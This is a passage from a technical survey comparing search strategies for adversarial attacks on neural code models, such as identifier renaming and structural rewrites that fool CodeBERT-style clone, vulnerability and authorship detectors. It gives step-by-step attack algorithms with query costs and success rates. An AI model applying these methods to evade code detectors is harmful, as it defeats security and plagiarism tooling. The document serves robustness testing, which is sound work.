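In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find a vulnerability in a C or C++ project and produce an input that triggers it. They rewrote the projects using types of changes common in real development, such as moving repeated code into a shared helper function, checking return values, and moving unchanging calculations out of loops. The table shows how often GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded using OpenAI's Codex tool.

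| Changes | Success rate | Fall, in points | Sum of the separate falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | – | – |
| Helper function | 33.3% | 30.0 | – |
| Return checks | 36.7% | 26.6 | – |
| Loop calculations | 33.3% | 30.0 | – |
| Helper + checks | 26.7% | 36.6 | 56.6 |
| Helper + loops | 23.3% | 40.0 | 60.0 |
| Checks + loops | 30.0% | 33.3 | 56.6 |
| All three | 20.0% | 43.3 | 86.6 |

Every combination lowered the success rate more than its strongest member did alone, but much less than the sum of the separate falls. That sum can overstate the expected damage, because a success rate can't fall below zero. Comparing proportions is fairer and gives the same result. If each change had cut the success rate by its own fixed proportion, all three together would have left about 10%, half the measured rate. Zhu and colleagues write that the degradation "compounds", which is true in that more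 changes did more harm. On average, though, the three changes show diminishing returns, the pattern that suits greedy search.

By contrast, in another pair of edits, adding locks around shared data helped the agents when applied alone but hurt them when functions were also turned into templates. Locks alone raised Claude Opus 5's success rate from 26.7% to 30.0%, templates alone lowered it to 23.3%, and both together lowered it to 16.7%. Claude Sonnet 5's rate rose from 16.7% to 26.7% with locks alone, but fell to 13.3% with templates alone and 10.0% with both.

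A greedy search could still find this pair if it chose among all the changes at each step. It would take the templates first and then find that locks lower the rate further. A search that tried the changes in a fixed order, starting with locks, would reject locks and never try them again.

The samples are too small to answer the question. These rates are all multiples of about 3.3 points, which is consistent with 30 runs each, so the gap between 23.3% and 16.7% could be a difference of two runs. Rates for individual changes also varied by up to 6 points as the number of repeats increased. Because a language model carried out each rewrite, the helper function in a combined version may also differ from the one tested alone.

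Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence of reinforcement in *Capture the Flags*. They tested 13 configurations of language models released in 2025, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, on security puzzles written in Python. The models made 1,040 attempts at each version of the puzzles.

| Inserted code | Success rate | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | – |
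| Loops | 88.5% | 9.5 |
| Conditionals | 95.1% | 2.9 |
| Functions | 94.3% | 3.7 |
| Comments | 97.0% | 1.0 |
| All four | 64.0% | 34.0 |

The separate falls add up to 17.1 points, half of the combined fall. Length probably doesn't explain the difference, because the combined version contained less of each insertion and was about as long as the others. Renaming also had a larger effect in combination, causing a fall of 0.7 points on the original puzzles but 8.3 points on the version with all four insertions. A greedy search that ranked edits by their separate effects would have put renaming last.

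Much of this reinforcement may come from the token limit. Each attempt had a budget of 200,000 tokens, and 97.9% of failures happened because the agent ran out. Two edits that each use half of an agent's spare tokens would cause a failure together, even though neither would do visible harm alone. Honarvar and colleagues did not test larger budgets, so we can't tell from their results whether the same edits would reinforce each other without the limit.

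These rates are all averages over many tasks, while a greedy search works on one program at a time. Average returns can diminish even if two edits strongly reinforce each other on some programs. A tester has to measure how edits combine on the particular model and set of programs being tested.

### Trying other orders

The check that takes the fewest queries is to rerun the search with the variables in other orders. For `longestRun`, ten random orders take at most 1,501 queries. Each run should continue after its first success so that the final scores are comparable.

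If the effects are independent and no two variables need the same name, every search order ends with the same score. Different final scores therefore show that the effects interact or that variables need the same names, and the best run is at least as good an attack as the first. If 20% of orders lead to an adversarial example, trying ten random orders gives an 89% chance of finding one.

Identical scores are much weaker evidence. In the first invented example, both orders end at 0.80. The scores from the first step can help here. If every candidate ties, the objective is flat. If every candidate scores worse than the original, the search has to make two edits at once to get started, and changing the order doesn't let it do that.

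### Testing all pairs

On small programs, a tester can measure interactions directly by running every pair of edits. For `longestRun`, the original, all single renamings and all pairs come to 9,151 programs. The interaction between edits a and b is:

I(a, b) = f(a and b) − f(a) − f(b)

A positive value means the edits reinforce each other. If f is the fall in probability, the value is 0.58 for the pair in the first example. In the second example, it is 0.03 for a1 with b and 0.43 for a2 with b. A single positive value proves that f is not submodular. It is most important to count the pairs that fool the model although neither edit alone lowers the true label's probability, because a search that accepts only improvements is most likely to miss them.

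Greedy search can also start from pairs of edits. Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978), in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, analysed a method that tries every set of q edits and completes each one greedily. With a limit of five edits, the guarantee for a monotone submodular objective rises from 67% of the optimum for plain greedy search to 75% with q = 1 and 82% with q = 2. They proved that no method with the same order of computation can guarantee more.

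The extra certainty takes many queries. Suppose a tester may insert a line of dead code at up to five of 50 places. Plain greedy search tries up to 240 edited programs. Running greedy search from each of the 1,225 pairs takes about 173,000 further queries. There are 2.1 million ways to choose exactly five places. Even testing every pair can miss an effect that needs three edits at once.

### Comparing with the true optimum

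The most informative check is to run greedy and exhaustive search on the same small programs, with the same candidates and objective. With five names for each of five variables, the exhaustive search covers 7,776 programs. The tester can then calculate how much of the possible improvement the greedy search achieved:

share = (original score − greedy score) / (original score − best score)

Here the score is the true label's probability, and both searches must run to the end. The share is zero in the first invented example and 0.25 / 0.60, or 42%, in the second. A high average share doesn't guarantee many successful attacks, because greedy search may repeatedly stop just short of the decision boundary, so the tester should also count the programs on which only exhaustive search found a failure. If exhaustive search fools the model on 40 programs and greedy search on 34 of them, greedy search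 has missed 15% of the vulnerable programs.

Tests on small programs may make greedy search look better than it is, because larger programs have more sites that can interact. Reducing what the model reads can help. Bielik and Vechev note that after their method removes the irrelevant parts of a program's representation, the remainder is sometimes small enough for a tester to check every valid renaming. With such a model, a tester can compare greedy search with exhaustive search even on a long program, provided that the prediction depends on only a few names.

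## Searches that widen or escape the greedy path

The searches below avoid one or both of the failures that opened the previous section, where greedy search committed to the wrong name or rejected two edits that worked only together. Most need more queries than greedy search but far fewer than exhaustive search.

These methods do not prove that no adversarial example exists, because each tests only a small part of the space. A beam search that follows five programs at a time, for example, tests at most 0.006% of the 28.6 million versions of `longestRun`.

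| Search | What it adds to greedy search | Most queries on `longestRun` |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, variable and name chosen together | – | 451 |
| Beam search, five programs wide | Keeps runners-up that may become best later | 1,651 |
| Greedy with non-improving moves | Continues through a temporary loss | 451 |
| Metropolis–Hastings sampling, 100 steps of 30 names | Continues through losses and can undo earlier edits | 3,000 |
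| Genetic algorithm, as in ALERT | Recombines and changes earlier edits | 1,600 on top of the greedy stage |
| Monte Carlo tree search | Judges a first edit by what can follow it | Set by the tester |
| Joint optimisation | Adjusts sites and names together | Uses gradients instead |
| Bayesian optimisation | Learns from failed attempts | Set by the tester |

### Beam search

Beam search follows several programs at once. At each step it tries every remaining edit on each program, pools the results and keeps the best B, where B is the beam width. It is greedy search when B is one and becomes exhaustive when B is unlimited.

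In the dead-end example of the previous section, greedy search chose a1, which lowered the true label's probability to 0.60, over a2, which lowered it to 0.65. A beam of two keeps both. Adding b then lowers the probability to 0.55 after a1 and 0.20 after a2, so the attack succeeds. But if another name had lowered the probability to between 0.60 and 0.65 in the first step, a2 would have dropped out of the beam and the attack would have failed. This can easily happen when the beam keeps only two of 150 candidates.

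On `longestRun`, the first step takes 150 queries. Each later step tries the remaining variables on all B programs, so the most queries a beam search can need is:

1 + 150 + B × (120 + 90 + 60 + 30) = 151 + 300B

That gives 751 queries for a width of two, 1,051 for three and 1,651 for five. The number is a little lower if the search stores its results, because renaming `run` and then `best` produces the same program as renaming them in the opposite order.

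### BeamAttack

BeamAttack, by Du and colleagues, combines beam search with a fixed rule for where to look first. To find out which identifiers matter, they restricted existing attacks to renaming identifiers in one type of statement at a time. The table shows how often MHM, a random search described below, fooled CodeBERT under this restriction with at most three renamings. "Method" refers to the method's name and its parameters.

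| Statement | Clone detection | Vulnerability detection | Code summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| `for` | 26.05% | 18.40% | 35.14% |
| `if` | 23.37% | 21.07% | 32.40% |
| `try` | 23.89% | 15.24% | 30.77% |
| Method | 17.90% | 19.81% | 88.81% |
| `throw` | 13.39% | 7.37% | 27.12% |
| `return` | 11.26% | 10.60% | 29.77% |

The 88.81% figure is unsurprising because a method's name often summarizes what it does. The smaller differences are harder to interpret because each row covers different programs. Only 741 of the 4,000 clone-detection programs had a `for` statement to attack, and programs with loops may be longer. Du and colleagues found that attacks generally succeed more often on programs with more identifiers, so part of the apparent effect of `for` may come from other features of the programs that contain it.

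BeamAttack uses this ranking as follows:

1. Group the program's identifiers by statement type, and start with the most promising type for the task.
2. For each program in the beam and each identifier in the group, try 30 names that suit the context, and keep the most damaging one.
3. Pool the new programs with the old ones and keep the best B. Repeat this for a limited number of rounds, with fewer rounds for less promising statement types.
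4. Move on to the next statement type with the programs in the beam.
5. After the last type, run one more beam search over the identifiers that already have new names.

For vulnerability detection, the search in `longestRun` would start with `run` and `best`, the two variables in the `if` statement. The beam is two programs wide for clone detection, three for vulnerability detection and five for summarisation. Du and colleagues chose these widths to balance success against running time, and varied them because the number of identifiers differs between tasks.

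Step 2 passes on only one name per identifier, so the programs in the beam differ more in which variables are renamed than in the names given to the same variable. In the dead-end example, a2 would not enter the beam at first, but the program with only b would. Trying both names for x on that program would then uncover a2.

The last step reconsiders names that the search discarded earlier. As Du and colleagues explain, an identifier can have only one name in the finished program, so the search discards names that are second best at the time, and some of these would have become the best after later renamings. The last step still changes one identifier at a time, so it may miss an improvement that requires two new names together.

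Du and colleagues compared BeamAttack with the full version of ALERT on three models and three tasks, with two datasets per task. BeamAttack had the higher success rate in all 18 settings and needed fewer queries in 15. It averaged 1,690 queries and ALERT averaged 1,920. The reported 20.85% average gain in success rate is relative. Across 15 of the settings, BeamAttack's success rate averaged 28.4% and ALERT's 23.5%, a difference of about five percentage points.

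This comparison doesn't show how much the beam contributed, because BeamAttack also orders the identifiers differently, updates its lists of names during the attack and revisits earlier choices. The statement ranking also came from the test programs used in half of the comparison, though BeamAttack kept its lead on the three datasets not used for the ranking.

BeamAttack's lead over ALERT also did not hold up in a later test by Duan and colleagues on CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5. BeamAttack averaged 14.16% on clone detection and 37.26% on summarisation, while ALERT averaged 17.85% and 48.44%.

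### A beam over sequences of transformations

The same idea works for structural edits. *Auto-SPT* (December 2025) uses the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to invent transformations and write code that applies them. It generates 20 versions of each program and keeps the one that most reduces a clone detector's score while preserving behaviour on unit tests. Using the language model costs less than $50 in total, and the resulting code can then transform any number of programs.

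A beam search combines them. Each round applies every transformation to each of the five programs in the beam, discards results that are invalid or fail the unit tests, and keeps the five that the detector scores as least similar to the original. The next beam includes only programs created in that round, so the search can continue even when every score gets worse. The published pseudocode picks its final answer from the last beam, so it can lose a better program from an earlier round. Saving the best program found so far would prevent this without extra queries.

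With 20 transformations and ten rounds, the beam search tests at most 20 + 9 × 100 = 920 edited programs, compared with 200 for a greedy search. Applying a transformation, checking the result and scoring it takes about 0.04 seconds for GraphCodeBERT, so the beam search takes about 37 seconds per original program. Trying all 10 trillion sequences of ten transformations would take around 13,000 years.

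The table shows the average distance the search reached after ten rounds, where 0 means the detector recognises a clone and 1 means it does not. The four older edits are renaming, rewriting conditions, converting `for` loops to `while` loops and swapping `if` and `else` branches.

| Clone detector | Four older edits, earlier implementation | Four older edits, *Auto-SPT* implementation | The same four, five implementations each | 20 new edits |
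|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.243 | 0.514 | 0.533 | 0.947 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.092 | 0.115 | 0.147 | 0.721 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.285 | 0.292 | 0.390 | 0.803 |
| Snowflake Arctic Embed | 0.067 | 0.097 | 0.194 | 0.929 |

Every column uses the same search procedure, so the large differences come from the edits. The results show that using varied transformations matters a great deal, but they don't show that a beam search of width five does better than a greedy search with the same transformations.

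### Allowing a few steps in the wrong direction

A search can also get past a local optimum by accepting a step that doesn't improve the score. Duan and colleagues' attack, Strike (September 2026), does this in its renaming stage. At each step, it tries every name for every variable it has not yet renamed and makes the best available change, even if the score gets worse. It stops after two steps in a row without improvement and returns the best program it has found.

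This solves the example in which two edits only work together. The search accepts b even though it raises the true label's probability from 0.80 to 0.83. It then tries a, and the probability drops to 0.30. But if three edits had to be in place before any of them helped, the search would stop after the second. It would also fail in the dead-end example, because it never renames a variable twice and so can't replace a1 with a2.

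The extra step takes few queries. If no renaming of `longestRun` improves the score, an ordinary greedy search that chooses variable and name together stops after 151 queries, while Strike makes one more round of 120 and stops after 271.

Strike edits the program's structure before it renames anything. A language model, by default OpenChat-3.5, proposes ten rewrites for a block of code, and the attack keeps up to five that parse correctly and most resemble the original. Strike first inserts dead code, then replaces control structures, then reorders statements. For each type of edit, it tests three candidates at a time and builds on the best program so far. After two batches without improvement, it reduces the batch size by one. If no candidate helps and there are enough to test, it tries 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 12 programs for each type before stopping.

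Duan and colleagues measured what each part contributes by removing it. The table gives attack success rates averaged over clone detection, vulnerability detection and summarisation.

| Version of Strike | CodeBERT | CodeGPT | CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 76.95% | 65.86% | 64.74% |
| No dead code | 67.04% | 61.38% | 58.15% |
| No control-structure replacement | 69.76% | 58.63% | 55.76% |
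| No reordering | 71.36% | 60.55% | 57.31% |
| No structural edits | 63.04% | 53.23% | 48.38% |
| No renaming | 28.89% | 29.31% | 37.52% |

Renaming contributes most to the success rate, but structural edits add 13 to 16 points. The structural edits also appear to reinforce each other. For CodeBERT, removing each of the three types separately lowers the success rate by 9.9, 7.2 and 5.6 points, a total of 22.7, while removing all three together lowers it by only 13.9. The pattern is the same for the other two models. If the edits had diminishing returns, the separate losses could not add up to more than the combined loss. However, these success rates come from an imperfect search, so they are only indirect evidence of how the edits interact.

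None of these ablations removes the non-improving moves. The closest test, on clone detection with CodeBERT, ended the search after one, two or three such moves. With a limit of one, the search returns the same program as a greedy search that stops when nothing improves. Duan and colleagues plot the results and say that success levelled off around their default settings, so the benefit of non-improving moves remains poorly measured.

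### Metropolis–Hastings sampling

MHM, the random search mentioned above, can accept a worse program at any point and can also rename a variable again. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*, based it on Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a method for drawing random examples from a distribution that is too large to list. Each step works as follows:

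1. Pick one of the program's identifiers at random.
2. Pick a new name at random from a list of unused names.
3. Run the model on the renamed program x′ and compare it with the current program x.
4. Accept the change with a probability of min(1, α), where α = [1 − p(x′)] / [1 − p(x)] and p is the true label's probability.

The search always accepts a change that lowers p. It accepts a change that raises p from 0.80 to 0.85 with probability 0.15 / 0.20, or 75%. The rule is stricter when the model is confident. A rise of 0.01 is accepted 98% of the time when p starts at 0.50, but only half the time when p starts at 0.98.

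The search can therefore solve both examples from the previous section. It can accept either half of the useful pair and add the other half later, and it can replace a1 with a2 after adding b.

Zhang, Li and colleagues point out that every renaming is reversible, so the sampling eventually converges. This guarantee is weak because the search converges to visiting each program in proportion to 1 − p. Suppose the true label has a probability of 0.80 on every version of `longestRun` except one, where it is 0.30. Even with unlimited time, the search would visit that version only 0.70 / 0.20 = 3.5 times as often as any other, or about once in 8 million steps. In practice, testers stop much earlier. Yang, Shi and colleagues, and Du and colleagues, both limited MHM to 100 steps with 30 sampled names each, which allows up to 3,000 queries if every name takes one.

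In the original experiments, the models had to identify which of 104 contest problems a C or C++ program solved. MHM succeeded on 71.3% of programs against an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, and on 92.1% against ASTNN, which reads syntax trees. Before the attack, ASTNN was more accurate, at 98.2% compared with 92.9% for the LSTM.

The comparison method was a genetic attack designed for ordinary text. It changed the LSTM's answer on 92.5% of programs, but only 11.1% of its edited programs were valid, so its real success rate was 10.3%. This result shows why an attack needs edits suited to code, but it is only weak evidence about random sampling as a search method. The earlier comparison, in which ALERT's greedy stage beat MHM in all six settings, is better evidence that being able to escape a local optimum doesn't make up for choosing most steps at random.

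### Recombining edits with a genetic algorithm

ALERT runs a genetic algorithm only if its greedy stage fails. The algorithm keeps a population of edited programs, each represented as a list that pairs every variable with its current name.

The first population reuses the names that greedy search chose, but applies them one at a time. For `longestRun`, it contains five programs, each with a different variable renamed. The algorithm then creates 64 new programs per round in two ways:

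- Crossover, used 70% of the time, takes the first part of one list and the remainder of another. If one program renames only `best` and another only `run`, their child can have both new names.
- Mutation, used otherwise, gives one randomly chosen variable a random name from its list.

The algorithm then adds the new programs to the old ones and keeps the five on which the true label's probability has fallen furthest. It repeats this for ten rounds or five rounds per variable, whichever is more. For `longestRun`, this means 25 rounds and up to 1,600 queries, in addition to those made in the greedy stage.

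Mutation can bring back a name that greedy search passed over, such as a2 in the dead-end example. Crossover can test two edits together even if neither helps alone. But the population is small and selection depends only on the score, so the search may discard a program that needs one more edit to become useful.

Many of the queries can also be redundant. In the first round for `longestRun`, around 45 of the 64 new programs come from crossover. Parents with one renamed variable each can produce only ten different programs with two renamed variables, and all their other children repeat programs that the search has already generated.

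The genetic stage raised ALERT's average success rate from 34.30% to 39.06% on CodeBERT and from 42.17% to 48.79% on GraphCodeBERT. The largest gain was on authorship attribution with GraphCodeBERT, where it added 16 successes among 109 files. It also nearly tripled the number of queries, although the complete attack still used 49.62% fewer than MHM. Yang, Shi and colleagues did not compare the genetic stage with rerunning greedy search in different orders, which might achieve as much with the extra queries.

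### Monte Carlo tree search

Greedy search scores an edit by its immediate effect, while Monte Carlo tree search also accounts for what may follow by completing the program at random several times and averaging the results.

The search builds a tree with the original program at the root and one branch for each possible edit. In each round, it follows promising branches down the tree, adds a new edit at the end, makes further random edits, and runs the model on the resulting program. It then adds the result to the average of each branch on that path.

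To choose a branch, the search commonly uses this score:

average result + c × √(ln N / n)

N is the number of rounds that have passed through the current program, n is the number of those rounds that took this branch, and c is a constant. The second term is large for rarely tried branches, so the search returns to them even if their early results were poor.

In the dead-end example, let the result be 1 minus the true label's probability. After a1, a random completion either leaves y alone (0.40) or renames it to b (0.45), so the average result approaches 0.425. After a2, the results are 0.35 and 0.80, and the average approaches 0.575. The search would eventually prefer a2, although a1 looks better as a first edit.

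Tree search takes many queries on larger programs. `longestRun` has 150 possible first edits, so trying each once takes 150 queries, and one random completion gives little information about an edit. Suppose an edit works only if another variable gets one particular name. If a random completion picks evenly from the 30 new names and the original, it will include that name once in 31 attempts on average. Until then, the branch looks no better than the others. Tree search is more practical with a short list of transformations whose order matters, because each branch can be tried many times.

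### Optimising sites and names together

The methods so far choose edits by running the model on complete programs. Srikant and colleagues instead use gradients to choose sites and names as parts of one problem. They show why the site matters with a Python function that a model summarises as "set item". An earlier attack renamed a randomly chosen variable to `virtualname`, and the summary stayed the same. The gradient method used the same name at a different site, and the summary changed.

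The method represents a program's edits with two sets of numbers. One gives each site a value of 1 if the attack edits it and 0 if not, with at most k sites edited. The other records which word from the vocabulary goes into each site. A gradient can't act on such all-or-nothing choices, so the method temporarily allows fractions:

1. Give each site a weight between 0 and 1, and spread a total weight of 1 over the possible words for that site.
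2. Calculate how each weight affects the attack loss, and adjust the weights to improve it.
3. Correct the weights so that they stay within the limits.
4. After the last step, treat the weights as probabilities and draw actual programs from them.

Fractional weights let the search partly apply two edits before fully making either. In the example where a and b work only together, suppose the model's output for partial edits is the weighted average of the four probabilities. If both weights start at zero, increasing either one makes the attack worse, so the search stays where it is. If both start at 0.5, increasing either one helps because the other edit is already half in place, and the search moves towards the successful pair. The search can therefore still get stuck in a local optimum, depending on where it starts.

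Alternating between sites and words worked better than adjusting both at once. It takes twice as much computation per iteration but needed fewer iterations. The randomised smoothing adds to the computation because it averages the loss over ten slightly altered sets of word weights. All of this requires access to the model's weights.

Srikant and colleagues report a 52% improvement over the attack of Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2020) on a seq2seq model that summarises programs. The figure is relative, since they also describe it as a 1.5-fold increase in attack success rate. A baseline rate of 20%, for example, would rise to about 30%. The baseline uses gradients to choose words but picks the transformations and their sites at random. They report that choosing sites well helped by itself, but the 52% is for their best complete attack, which includes other improvements. Some of their edits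 insert print statements, so those edits do not preserve the program's semantics.

### Learning from failed attempts

A greedy search that tests 30 names for `run` keeps the best and never uses the other 29 scores again. ITGen, a 2025 attack, uses the results of failed attempts to decide what to test next.

It encodes each edited program as a bit vector, a list of zeros and ones. A simple encoding for `longestRun` would have 150 bits, one for each possible renaming, with at most one bit switched on per variable. Two programs that differ in the new name of one variable would differ in two bits. The number of differing bits measures how similar two programs are, so the search can use the score of one program to estimate the scores of programs it has not tested.

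The estimates come from Bayesian optimisation, which repeats the following steps:

1. Fit a statistical model to the programs tested so far. For any untested program, it predicts a score and how uncertain that score is.
2. Choose a program with a promising prediction or high uncertainty.
3. Run the neural code model on that program, and add the result to the data.

The next program can differ from the last one in several names, so the search does not need every step to help. Its success depends on how well the statistical model captures interactions between edits. In the example with a and b, each edit alone raises the true label's probability. A model that added up these effects would predict 0.88 for the pair, far from the actual 0.30, and the search would test the pair only because the model was uncertain about it. Fitting the model takes time but no queries.

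ITGen's abstract reports that it improves the attack success rate by an average of 47.98% over ALERT and 69.70% over BeamAttack. These figures are almost certainly relative, because if they were percentage points, ITGen's average success rate would be at least 69.70% and ALERT's would be almost 22 points higher than BeamAttack's. Duan and colleagues measured much lower rates and smaller differences on clone detection, the only task that ITGen's published code supports. Averaged over three models, ITGen succeeded on 20.65% of programs, ALERT on 17.85% and BeamAttack on 14.16%. ITGen led ALERT by 2.8 points (16% in relative terms) and BeamAttack by 6.5 points (46%), and it used fewer queries than either.

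## Measured success rates and query costs

Researchers who introduce a new attack usually compare it with older attacks that use different candidate names, so their results don't show how much the search itself contributed. Wen and colleagues ran seven searches with the same lists of names, then changed the lists and ran the searches again.

The attacks targeted CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 on four tasks: authorship attribution in Python, clone detection and problem classification in Java, and vulnerability detection in C. Every attack only renamed variables. In the main comparison, each variable had up to 30 candidate names that resembled the original. PWVS is a greedy search that re-ranks the remaining variables after each renaming.

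The table gives averages over the three models and four tasks.

| Search | Attack success rate | Published query count | Relative to greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, fixed order | 45.14% | 24,916 | 1.0 |
| Greedy, updated order (PWVS) | 46.13% | 31,404 | 1.3 |
| RNNS | 45.76% | 26,303 | 1.1 |
| Beam, two programs wide | 46.10% | 43,919 | 1.8 |
| CodeAttack | 46.03% | 134,595 | 5.4 |
| Genetic | 49.28% | 155,205 | 6.2 |
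| MHM | 38.00% | 177,469 | 7.1 |
| Random baseline | 26.19% | 824 | 0.03 |

The genetic search has the highest average success rate, but it beats greedy search by only about four points and uses 6.2 times as many queries. Wen and colleagues recommend greedy search to testers who have to balance success rate against the number of queries.

The random baseline is weaker than it needs to be. It used about one thirtieth as many queries as greedy search, and it seems to have drawn random strings instead of names from the shared lists, because its figures match only those reported for random strings. The 19-point gap between it and greedy search therefore overstates what guided search adds.

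### What one query count covers

The published counts are too large to be queries per program. Wen and colleagues limited MHM to 100 steps with 30 names per step, so it could make at most 3,000 queries per program, but its published average is 177,469.

The authorship results suggest that the average query counts may have been multiplied by 100, perhaps by the same code that turns success rates into percentages. CodeBERT identified who wrote 109 of the 132 test programs, and greedy search's average count for those 109 is 46,172.48, which gives a total of 5,032,800, to within rounding. The totals calculated from all 24 authorship averages, for eight searches and three models, are multiples of 100, as they would be if the true averages had been multiplied by 100.

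This is an inference from the arithmetic, and Wen and colleagues do not state it. Dividing by 100 gives 249 queries per program for greedy search, 439 for beam search, 1,552 for genetic search, 1,775 for MHM and 8 for the random baseline. These numbers are plausible, since Zhang and colleagues measured between 341 and 2,360 queries per program for ALERT, MHM and RNNS on similar tasks. All of the benchmark's query figures below are divided by 100, which does not change the ratios between searches.

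The arithmetic also indicates that the averages include failed attacks, although Wen and colleagues define the count as the queries used to generate successful adversarial code. Including failures can change the average a lot. If 60 of 100 attacks succeed after 50 queries each and the other 40 fail after 156 each, the average is 50 queries over the successes and 92 over all attacks.

### Reversals behind the average

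The genetic search's lead comes almost entirely from one model.

| Task | CodeBERT, greedy | CodeBERT, genetic | GraphCodeBERT, greedy | GraphCodeBERT, genetic | CodeT5, greedy | CodeT5, genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship attribution | 33.94% | 38.53% | 48.48% | 65.66% | 73.79% | 74.76% |
| Clone detection | 23.67% | 25.43% | 17.50% | 21.24% | 4.29% | 3.79% |
| Problem classification | 49.50% | 56.27% | 37.76% | 48.72% | 69.19% | 62.97% |
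| Vulnerability detection | 54.58% | 41.08% | 58.02% | 75.90% | 70.97% | 77.01% |
| Average | 40.42% | 40.33% | 40.44% | 52.88% | 54.56% | 54.63% |

On CodeBERT and CodeT5, the two searches succeed equally often on average. Greedy search has the higher success rate in three of the 12 settings. In vulnerability detection, its success rate is 13.5 points higher than that of exhaustive search on CodeBERT but 17.9 points lower on GraphCodeBERT.

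The CodeBERT reversal may be due more to how the genetic search was implemented than to the method itself. The genetic search averaged only about 263 queries there, although 59% of its attacks failed. With 64 new programs per round and at least ten rounds, a failed attack should generate at least 640 programs, so the failures alone would bring the average to about 377. The search may have ended early or skipped programs it had already tested. The same mismatch occurs in clone detection on CodeT5, another of the three cases where greedy search won.

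The averages also give each task equal weight. For CodeBERT, authorship attribution has 109 programs and problem classification has about 11,900, so one authorship program affects the average as much as 109 classification programs. The genetic search's 4.6-point lead on CodeBERT authorship is a difference of five programs.

### Better names or a better search

Wen and colleagues compared three kinds of candidate list. The "token-based" lists are the ones used in the main comparison. For the "code-based" lists, they took up to 500 suggestions from a pre-trained model and kept the 90 that least changed the embedding of the whole program. The third kind consists of random strings. In one C function, `pic` was replaced with `pc` using the token-based list, `pics` using the code-based list and `IXSfZ` using the random list.

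The table shows average success rates, with queries per program in brackets.

| Search | Random strings | Token-based names | Code-based names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.68% (61) | 45.14% (249) | 50.98% (344) |
| Beam | 47.09% (103) | 46.10% (439) | 52.32% (594) |
| Genetic | 53.22% (1,287) | 49.28% (1,552) | 53.52% (1,520) |
| MHM | 45.60% (740) | 38.00% (1,775) | 37.16% (1,707) |
| CodeAttack | 23.56% (165) | 46.03% (1,346) | 50.37% (1,855) |
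| RNNS | 45.62% (64) | 45.76% (263) | 51.70% (362) |

Greedy search with code-based names beats genetic search with token-based names, using less than a quarter of the queries. A tester using greedy search with token-based names would therefore gain more by switching to code-based names than by switching to genetic search. Part of the gain may come from longer lists, since the code-based lists can hold three times as many names. Comparing lists of equal length would show whether it does.

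Code-based names did not help on every task. In clone detection, they lowered greedy search's success rate from 15.16% to 11.77%. This contradicts the article's conclusion, which reports an improvement on this task. Random strings did worst in clone detection (3.72%) but best in vulnerability detection (69.41%).

Random strings are also easy to spot. Three developers, each with more than five years' experience, rated edited programs from the authorship task as natural, unnatural or hard to judge. On a scale where 100% means every program looked unnatural, random strings averaged 98%, code-based names 28% and token-based names 8%. So code-based names succeed more often than token-based names but look somewhat less natural. The sample was small and covered only one task.

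Differences in candidates can also explain why the same search's success rate varies so much between papers. Against CodeBERT on Java250, MHM succeeded on 34.92% of programs in tests by Wen and colleagues but on 74.03% in tests by Zhang and colleagues, who drew its candidate names from a general vocabulary. When Wen and colleagues gave MHM random strings instead of token-based names, its average success rate on this task rose from 38.92% to 59.91%.

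RNNS shows the same pattern. It beat ALERT in all 18 of Zhang and colleagues' settings when it used its own large collection of names, but it leads plain greedy search by only 0.6 to 0.7 points when both use the same lists. The second comparison may leave out part of RNNS, because Wen and colleagues describe their version as a greedy search with RNNS's ranking and don't mention the moving search point that guides the original towards promising names.

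The choice of search can matter more when the list of names is very long. Zhang and colleagues gave RNNS's list of names to two attacks designed for ordinary text. One uses particle swarm optimisation, which moves a population of solutions towards the best ones found so far. The other uses locality-sensitive hashing, which groups similar inputs to save queries. The table shows the results on CodeBERT.

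| Task | RNNS | Particle swarm | Hashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | 69.18% (588) | 63.63% (3,945) | 26.62% (322) |
| Authorship attribution | 73.39% (1,030) | 52.29% (4,350) | 19.26% (459) |
| Java250 | 75.12% (816) | 47.30% (5,076) | 31.58% (397) |

Particle swarm used 4.2 to 6.7 times as many queries as RNNS and still succeeded less often. The hashing attack used about half as many, but its success rate was 43 to 54 percentage points lower.

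Candidate quality affects structural edits too. Duan and colleagues replaced OpenChat-3.5, the language model that proposes Strike's rewrites, with GPT-5-nano. In vulnerability detection on CodeGPT, this cut average queries from 1,409 to 332 and the success rate from 98.82% to 91.54%.

### The order of the variables

Wen and colleagues tested whether it helps to rank the variables again after each edit. In greedy search, re-ranking raised the average success rate by 1.0 percentage point with token-based names and required 26% more queries. With code-based names, it raised the rate by 0.8 points and required 20% more queries.

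They also tried five orders with beam search. In the table, "hiding" is the standard greedy procedure's ranking method, and "preset names" is the one RNNS uses.

| Order | Token-based names | Code-based names |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 45.88% (514) | 51.40% (719) |
| Fixed, hiding | 46.10% (439) | 52.32% (594) |
| Fixed, preset names | 46.55% (460) | 52.48% (623) |
| Updated, hiding | 46.67% (549) | 52.87% (708) |
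| Updated, preset names | 47.39% (1,615) | 53.44% (1,693) |

Even the best order raises the success rate by only 1.5 to 2.0 points over a random one, probably because a search that doesn't succeed early tries every variable anyway. Ranking by hiding uses 15% to 17% fewer queries than a random order. Updating a ranking based on preset names takes many more queries than updating one based on hiding. For `longestRun`, with 16 preset names, it would take up to 224 queries, compared with 14 for hiding.

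With code-based names and the order that uses the most queries, beam search has a success rate of 53.44%, almost the same as the genetic search's 53.52%. The two also need similar numbers of queries, so this benchmark gives little reason to prefer one over the other.

These differences are much smaller than the 25-point difference that Yoo, Morris and colleagues found between two greedy searches on text. The stronger of the two chose each word together with its replacement, whereas PWVS, as Wen and colleagues describe it, only updates the ranking.

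### Running two searches on the same program

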